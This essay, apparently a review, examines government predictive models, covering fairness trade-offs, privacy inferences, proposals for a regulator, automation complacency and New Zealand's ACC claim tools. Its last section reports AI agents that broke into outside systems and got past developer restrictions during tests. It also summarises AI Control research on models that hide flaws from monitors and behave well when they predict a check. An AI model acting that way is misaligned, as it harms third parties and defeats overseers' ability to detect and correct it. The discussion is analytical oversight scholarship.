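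A judge who sorts the same 200 people into high and low risk without a computer faces the same choice, even if nobody counts the errors. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people recruited online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of Broward County defendants. The descriptions left out race, but the participants still wrongly predicted reoffending for 37% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 27% of the white defendants who did not.

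*A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* discusses these statistical definitions, and Gavaghan and colleagues advise government agencies to choose the kind of fairness that suits each use. The advice is sensible, but the agency still has to make a hard choice. In the example, a court could equalise false alarms only by releasing some members of Group A while detaining members of Group B with the same estimated risk. If it keeps the scores calibrated, far more harmless people in Group A will be detained. False alarms seem especially important when the result is detention, while misses matter more when an agency is deciding whom to offer help.

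The base rates are also open to question, because courts and researchers mostly know about arrests. In practice, "reoffending" often means being arrested again. If police watch Group A more closely, part of the gap between 50% and 20% comes from the closer policing. A tool can be perfectly calibrated to those arrests and still overstate how much more crime Group A commits.

### Traits that nobody disclosed

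The correlations that let other variables stand in for ethnicity in RoC\*RoI can also reveal private facts about people without anyone having to ask them. A shop may work out from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant before she has told her family, and a hostile government could try to infer people's sexual orientation from their online activity.

Privacy law has traditionally relied on purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation should collect personal data for a stated purpose and use them only for that. Machine learning often depends on finding new uses for old data, which conflicts with this rule. Consent was supposed to resolve the conflict, but Gavaghan and colleagues consider it close to meaningless when people must accept long privacy terms to use a bank or see their medical information.

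Organisations can avoid some of these limits by removing names from the data. New Zealand's Privacy Act of 1993 allowed an agency to reuse information if it reasonably believed that nobody would be identified. But a record without a name may still contain a birth date, sex and postcode, and few people share all three. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched supposedly anonymous hospital records with a voter list and found the governor of Massachusetts's records. An agency may also reasonably believe that data is anonymous when it releases it, but turn out to be wrong years later, once other data sets and better methods are available. In 2018 the United Kingdom made it a crime to re-identify people knowingly or recklessly without the consent of whoever controls the data, subject to some defences.

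Inferences cause a different problem, since the sensitive fact may not appear in any data set until a model produces it. A tax office's model might flag a return as fraudulent because of unusually large losses over several years, which the taxpayer did disclose. Gavaghan and colleagues separate two legal questions: whether the office needs consent to draw the inference, and whether the resulting suspicion counts as personal data that the taxpayer can see and correct.

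They recommended that New Zealand's parliament consider a "right to reasonable inferences", which Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute had proposed. An organisation that makes important inferences about people would have to justify them in advance by showing why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision and whether the method is reliable. People could then challenge inferences they thought unreasonable. This would protect the pregnant customer better than a ban on collecting medical data, because the shop never collected any.

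Privacy and fairness can also conflict. An agency that holds no data on ethnicity can't misuse it, but it can't calculate whether its false alarms fall mainly on Māori. Someone has to hold the sensitive data to check this, which is one reason to give the job to a body with legal duties and no interest in the result.

### From individual rights to a regulator

A member of Group A who wrongly receives a high score can ask for reasons, but she won't learn from them that the tool wrongly flags 64% of people like her and only 10% of people in Group B. Gavaghan also warned in the University of Otago press release that people in her position often have little money or power.

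Individual complaints can also fail for legal reasons. In a 2010 case, New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner found that a fully automated transfer of data from a debt collector to a credit reporter broke the rule on accuracy. But the woman who complained couldn't show that the breach had harmed her, which the law required for most complaints.

Gavaghan and colleagues therefore proposed an independent regulator for the government's predictive models. It would issue guidelines, keep a public register of the models, publish an annual report and monitor their effects. A department that wanted to use a model would first assess its accuracy and its effects on privacy and human rights, then send the results to the regulator. The regulator could approve the plan, impose conditions or, in rare cases, refuse permission. The department would have to report again every one to three years.

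New uses of old models would need the same review. *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a screening tool for young offenders, which would have raised quite different ethical questions if officials had used it to choose who went to a boot camp.

The book's comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggests something stricter, since the FDA requires evidence that a drug is safe and effective before anyone may sell it. In 2017, the lawyer Andrew Tutt had proposed a similar agency for algorithms. It would require advance approval only for the most opaque, complex and dangerous ones, and would penalize the use of a model outside its approved purpose. In the Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist David Parry argued that the New Zealand report understated the risks. He wanted a regulator like a medicines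 agency that would demand independent studies, monitor outcomes and be able to stop an algorithm's use. The idea later spread well beyond government models. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes a growing number of people in 2023, including industry leaders, who wanted closer scrutiny of AI before its release.

The comparison with drugs has limits because a drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, while a developer can retrain a model every month. Monitoring after approval is therefore more important for models than for most drugs.

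Others have opposed a single agency. The House of Lords committee on AI preferred to leave the work to existing regulators, which already know their sectors. Andrea Coravos and colleagues, who also admired drug regulation, thought that health regulators should oversee medical algorithms and financial regulators should oversee financial ones. The legal scholar Chris Reed argued that it was too early to create a single agency, because a regulator needs to know the risks before it can choose its principles. Gavaghan and colleagues answered that the risks of predictive models in government were already fairly clear. They added that without a single agency, a government department would have to consult several bodies, none of which clearly had the expertise to test a model for accuracy or bias.

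The book's case for a central body is convincing about testing, because every sector needs the same scarce statistical skills. It is less convincing about what counts as fair, since a false alarm in cancer screening differs greatly from one in a bail hearing. A central body could do the testing while sector regulators decide which errors are acceptable. *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* allows for sharing the work in this way and suggests that an existing body might take on the new role.

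### Regulation in late 2026

According to Gavaghan and colleagues, 26 countries had a national AI strategy or assessment at the end of 2018, but none had regulated AI in general. The European Union has since done so with its AI Act of 2024, which sets stricter rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for such uses until as late as December 2027. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

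Illinois has gone further on independent checking, but for a different kind of system. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes the state's new law as the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028 and won't show borrowers whether a bank's credit model is fair.

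Under New Zealand's voluntary Algorithm Charter of 2020, government agencies promised to use algorithms in ways that keep the public's trust. Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (2026), in *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI*, found that the charter lacked detail and enforcement. The government later added a toolkit for assessing an algorithm's impact, but no agency has published a completed assessment.

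Knott also co-wrote the 2019 report and the book, yet in this paper Bocacao, Knott and colleagues argue that existing law is already adequate for the government's own AI, though they agree with experts who want new rules for AI's wider harms. The Official Information Act gives people a right to reasons, the Privacy Act limits how agencies use personal data, and the Ombudsman can investigate decisions that are unjust or improperly discriminatory. Bocacao and colleagues mainly complain that officials face a confusing mass of overlapping guidance, and they propose combining it in a single manual. They also want agencies to publish their impact assessments on a government website, creating a register much like the one proposed in 2019.

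A clear manual would help officials who want to comply, but the charter's record suggests that many agencies won't publish assessments unless someone can force them to. The Ombudsman could investigate a suspicious pattern of decisions, but would need the error rates for each group to find it. Under the 2019 proposal, a regulator would have collected those rates.

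## Can people stay in control of automated decisions, and who answers for them?

When a model informs a decision about one person, the main safeguard is usually an official who sees the model's output and can overrule it. *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* has a chapter on why this safeguard is weak. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan had already made the argument in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, a 2019 paper in *Minds and Machines*. They use "the control problem" to mean the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to become complacent, rely on it too heavily or doubt their own judgement. AI safety researchers use the same phrase for the task of keeping very capable AI under human control.

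### Why a good machine is hard to supervise

The idea comes from the automation of factories and cockpits. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on the person watching it. Zerilli and colleagues identify four difficulties in watching such systems.

Organisations bring in a computer because it works faster or weighs more factors than a person can, so a human supervisor can't check its decisions as it makes them. In high-speed financial trading, many more bad trades may go through while the supervisor is still working out what went wrong. Supervision also requires sustained attention, and even a highly motivated person can't keep that up for more than about half an hour when almost nothing is happening on the screen.

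The attitude problem takes two forms. In automation complacency, the supervisor assumes that the machine is infallible and stops checking. In automation bias, the supervisor accepts the machine's answer over other evidence, even what they can see for themselves. Finally, supervisors lose skills they rarely use. A pilot who rarely flies by hand gets worse at it, but still has to take over when something has gone wrong.

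A study of Polish colonoscopy clinics by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggests that skills can fade quickly. Before the clinics introduced an AI aid, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22% of the patients they examined without the aid. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

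Zerilli and colleagues concentrate on attitude, and report that people generally notice more failures when a machine is less reliable. Zerilli's slides for a lawyers' conference, *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019), quote a driving study's conclusion that automation is "most dangerous when it behaves in a consistent and reliable manner" most of the time. Some invented numbers show how this could happen:

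| Machine | Errors per 1,000 decisions | Share the supervisor catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Good | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| Nearly perfect | 1 | 0% | 1 |

The good machine makes a fifth as many mistakes as the crude one, but more of its mistakes reach the public because its supervisor is less vigilant. The nearly perfect machine's supervisor is useless, but this hardly matters because the machine makes so few mistakes. The good machine's result depends on how far its supervisor's vigilance drops. If the supervisor caught 60% of its 20 errors, only eight would get through and the improvement would be worth having.

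In 2019 there was little direct evidence about predictive models. Zerilli and colleagues cited Virginia Eubanks's account of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child abuse were tempted to move their risk estimates towards the software's. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) later studied the same county during a period when a fault made the software display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They also had the caller's report and the family's records, which gave them more information than someone watching a screen would have.

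### Designing around complacency

Zerilli and colleagues don't think anyone can cure complacency, but they think designers can work around it. They doubt that training helps much, because experts are as prone to complacency as novices, and briefings about automation bias don't seem to reduce that bias. They also doubt that the written warnings Wisconsin judges must receive with COMPAS scores help much. Adding more reviewers may not help either, since people who share a task often put in less effort than they would alone.

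They are more hopeful about making supervisors answer for their accuracy, which reduced automation bias in an experiment published in 2000. They also like catch trials, in which managers deliberately insert errors to see whether anyone notices. These trials make a dependable machine seem less dependable, which gives people a reason to keep checking.

For high-stakes decisions, this leaves three options. One is for an agency to use a tool whose faults are obvious enough that nobody will trust it blindly. A parole board, for example, might consult a rough reoffending score because it draws on far more cases than any member could remember, but still weigh the whole question itself. The danger is that the tool gradually improves and people become complacent again without noticing. Board members could make up their minds before they look at the score, though Zerilli and colleagues admit that this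 comes close to telling them not to use it.

A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence favours complementary allocation, in which people and machines handle separate parts of a task. At an airport, an electronic gate can check passports while officers and sniffer dogs look for drugs. The officers don't supervise the gate, so they can't become complacent about it. But the gate has to be reliable enough to work alone, or somebody will have to watch it and the problem of complacency will return. Dividing a decision into smaller parts makes it easier to find a machine reliable enough to handle one of them alone. Where people and machines are about equally good at a part, they can take turns, which keeps the people in practice.

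The remaining option is to wait until a machine is good enough to take over the whole decision. The 2019 paper is unclear about how good that is, because it treats "near perfect" and "better-than-human" as the same standard. In one of its own examples, software predicted 75% of the US Supreme Court's rulings correctly, compared with 60% for a group of legal experts. The software did better than the experts but was still wrong a quarter of the time. A complacent supervisor would miss those errors, and a confident one might add more by overruling correct predictions.

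Gavaghan and colleagues warned in the New Zealand report that a promise to keep a "human in the loop" could become a "regulatory placebo", and could even make a system less accurate. They still thought human involvement useful where a system is unreliable, where some factors are hard to automate or where discretion is desirable. They said people with a right to human involvement would also need a right to know that a machine is involved, since otherwise they would not think to ask for a human.

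### Two tools at New Zealand's accident insurer

The main case study in the 2019 paper is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which runs a compulsory state scheme that has paid for treatment and lost earnings after accidents since 1974, whoever was at fault. ACC receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. Staff used to process every claim by hand, although ACC (2018) found that about 90% needed no further information.

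In September 2018 ACC introduced a system that can accept a claim or pass it to staff but can't decline one. Zerilli and colleagues describe three checkpoints:

1. The software checks that the form is complete and that the claimant appears eligible.
2. It searches the description of the accident for words that fit a known type, such as a fall or a rugby accident.
3. A model built from 12 million earlier claims estimates the probability that ACC should accept this one. If the score is high enough, the system accepts the claim. If it falls just short, a further model can still let the claim through as simple and cheap.

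A claim that fails any checkpoint goes to a staff member. ACC describes the second checkpoint differently. It says it used the accident types for injury-prevention statistics, not for approval, though certain warning words on the form did lower a claim's score.

The models use logistic regression, the weighted-sum method from the lending example, partly because it lets staff see how each input affected the score. The diagnosis counts for much more than all the other inputs combined. If a claim lists both an ankle sprain and alcohol poisoning, the whole claim goes to staff, because ACC doesn't usually cover the poisoning.

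Zerilli and colleagues admired this design because it turns a high-stakes decision into a low-stakes one. If the model makes a mistake, ACC pays a claim it might have refused, and no injured person loses support. Warren Forster, a researcher and advocate for claimants, was more critical before the launch, according to the Otago Daily Times' *ACC criticised for lack of transparency on new claims process*. He praised ACC for testing the model but thought its data on declined claims were inaccurate, and disputed that claimants had agreed to this use of their records.

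The first year went well by ACC's own measures. An internal review from October 2019, attached to ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2022), counted 1.18 million automated acceptances. ACC automatically accepted 70% of non-specialist claims at first and raised this to 90% early in 2019. The share of claims approved within an hour rose from under 20% to 65%. Staff checked about 650 automatic acceptances a week, and ACC later declined seven of the first 37,000.

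That is about one error in 5,300 claims, so the checking team would see one roughly every eight weeks. Bainbridge expected people to fail at this kind of work, and some of the apparent accuracy may come from tired checkers missing errors. ACC could test this with a catch trial, adding a few claims that it knows it shouldn't cover. The figure also doesn't measure whether staff were fair to the people whose claims the system passed to them.

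ACC has since introduced HICO, a tool for finding people who may no longer qualify for payments. Bradley (2026), in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants*, reports that it uses a version of Anthropic's Claude language model to read medical notes and transcripts of calls with people receiving weekly compensation for minor injuries such as sprains. ACC began a trial in October 2025 and rolled the tool out in June 2026. According to internal documents, the goal was to find claims that clinical advisers could suspend quickly. The first version flagged roughly 80% of claims for possible suspension, and ACC replaced it after human checks found false positives.

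ACC stresses that people make all the decisions. But in the trial, the tool labelled claims "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess", and only those labelled "suspend" were reviewed. Staff had to treat these as high priority. If they referred a claim to a clinical adviser, they were instructed to ask why the adviser thought the person's incapacity was not related to the covered injury. Advisers recommended suspension in 23.5% of the cases the tool selected and about 15% of those staff selected. ACC listed staff relying too much on the tool as one of the risks.

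The higher rate could mean that HICO is better at finding people who have recovered, or that its label and the leading question influence the reviewers. The published figures can't separate these explanations. ACC could test them by mixing flagged and unflagged claims and hiding the labels from the advisers. Before the rollout, RNZ's *ACC's use of AI to help decide who gets help shocks advocate* (2025) reported Forster's worry that a person recorded as having a sprain may actually have a torn tendon or have been misdiagnosed. A reviewer who trusts the record would miss this.

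HICO can account for little of the recent rise in suspension letters, from 17,310 in all of 2021 to 68,147 between January and October 2026. Walton (2026), in *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions*, reports that HICO had flagged only about 2,100 claims. The number of letters had also doubled in 2025, mostly before the trial began, and ACC says it now sends them for more reasons, such as an expired medical certificate. ACC made no change in half of the flagged claims and increased, modified or suspended the person's support in the other half, but its deputy chief executive couldn't say how many it had suspended.

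HICO is formally under closer human control than the older system because a person decides every case. But it is also more dangerous, since an injured person can lose their income if the reviewer is careless. Limiting what the machine could do protected claimants better than promising that someone would check its output.

### Later evidence on human oversight

Recent experiments support the authors' doubts about training. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those given correct advice scored 85% on average, while those given advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white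 and non-white candidates about equally often. When the advice was biased, they followed it up to 90% of the time.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies partly on the remedy these results call into question. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that supervisors can understand their limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. The doctors in Pakistan had more preparation than many supervisors will get, and the wrong advice still misled them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Working separately should reduce the loafing that worried Zerilli and colleagues, but both people may still trust the same wrong match.

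Even an attentive supervisor may not improve the result. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. This supports the 2019 paper's strict form of complementary allocation, in which people don't interfere with the machine's part of the work.

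The Swedish mammography trial in *The Lancet* is a good reason not to apply that rule everywhere. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) followed about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. The software marked suspicious areas and sorted scans by risk. A radiologist still read every scan, and a second read the riskiest ones. The radiologists and an imperfect machine were therefore working on the same question, and any loss of vigilance did not outweigh the benefit. The arrangement may have worked because the software also directed the radiologists' attention to the scans that needed it most.

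Microsoft's study in *Science* is harder to fit into this scheme. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult simulated cases, while generalist doctors with reference materials managed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The 2019 paper's two standards give opposite advice here, because the system is much better than the generalists on these tests but far from perfect. A generalist who overruled it would often replace a right answer with a wrong one, yet few patients would want it to work alone while it gets one case in five wrong. A specialist's second opinion on the cases where the system is least certain seems more useful than a generalist's signature on all of them, if the system can identify those cases.

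### Who is to blame?

Reimer thought the book should have discussed control together with responsibility and legitimacy instead of giving it a separate chapter. A 2018 crash in Arizona supports this. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's distraction, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to stop them becoming complacent about the automation. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over.

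The book explains responsibility with a story that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used to separate several meanings of "responsible". A sea captain gets drunk every night of a voyage, and the ship is lost in a storm. The captain had a duty to keep the passengers safe (role responsibility), and his drinking helped cause the loss (causal responsibility). He was sane enough to understand and control what he did (capacity responsibility), so a court could punish him for it (liability).

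All four fall on one person in the captain's case. Suppose instead that ACC wrongly stops an injured worker's payments after HICO flags the claim. The software helped cause the harm but has no duties and can't pay damages. The case manager made the decision but may have had little reason to doubt the flag. The engineers never saw the claim. This is called a responsibility gap. Reimer reports a similar example from the book, in which so many programmers contribute to a self-driving system that blaming any one of them seems unreasonable.

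The gap is narrower in law than in morals, because a court can hold an organisation liable when no single employee is at fault. ACC owes the worker the correct payment whether a person or a machine made the mistake. Its scheme also shows how a country can compensate injured people without first proving fault. But compensation doesn't satisfy everyone. Danaher, who co-wrote the book, argued in 2016 that robots could create a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves it.

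Public officials also generally can't hand a power given to them by statute to someone else, or bind themselves in advance to a fixed rule for using it, unless parliament allows it. Zerilli's slides compare improper delegation to rubber-stamping another person's advice, and "fettering" discretion to following a policy blindly. An official who always accepts a model's score might therefore be acting unlawfully, even if their own name is on the decision. Such complacency would be hard to prove from a single file.

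Parliaments can pass laws that authorise automated decisions. Australia's Migration Act lets a minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and New Zealand has recently moved the same way on welfare. A public service union objected that parliament had rushed through a law allowing automated benefit decisions (PSA, 2026). Officials defended such decisions as a "no-brainer", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026). Open authorisation is at least more honest than a meaningless human signature, but it gives claimants little protection unless the law also specifies who must correct mistakes and limits which decisions a machine may make against them.

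The book also discusses whether AI could itself be responsible. Legal responsibility doesn't require a mind, since companies can already be held legally responsible. But a court can seize a company's assets and question its directors. Making a program liable when it has no assets or directors would mainly protect the people who profit from it. Moral responsibility requires more, something like Hart's capacity to understand reasons and act on them. A credit model clearly lacks this capacity, but a language model that can discuss its reasons is a less obvious case. Even if such a system were partly to blame, that wouldn't excuse the organisation that chose to use it.

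### Stupid machines and capable ones

Zerilli made two claims in the 2021 statement. The first, that people were already giving up decisions to machines too stupid for the job, has held up well. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which the PSA also cites as a warning, averaged people's yearly income across fortnights and demanded repayments from welfare recipients whose earnings had varied. This calculation, simple enough to do by hand, led to hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts.

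The second claim, that runaway superintelligence is a distraction, looks much weaker in late 2026. Several leading companies have disclosed that their AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. These agents were not superintelligent, but they were skilled enough to break in and lacked the judgement, or the inclination, to stop. AI safety researchers worry that more capable systems will pursue goals their developers didn't intend and hide what they are doing.

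An agent that finishes days of skilled work in a few hours produces more than its supervisor can read, so Bainbridge's capacity problem still applies, on a larger scale. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested one response in *AI Control*. They assumed that a strong model might deliberately hide flaws in the code it wrote, used a weaker but more trusted model to rate how suspicious each piece looked, and reserved a small number of expert checks for the most suspicious pieces. As in the mammography trial, software determines where limited human attention goes.

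Random checks like ACC's suit accidental errors, which turn up at a fairly steady rate, but are much less useful against a system that behaves well whenever it predicts a check. ACC's best safeguard, a simple restriction that stops its model from declining claims, would also be much less useful against such a system. It works because the older model does not search for ways around it, but some of the agents in the 2026 tests got past the restrictions their developers had set.
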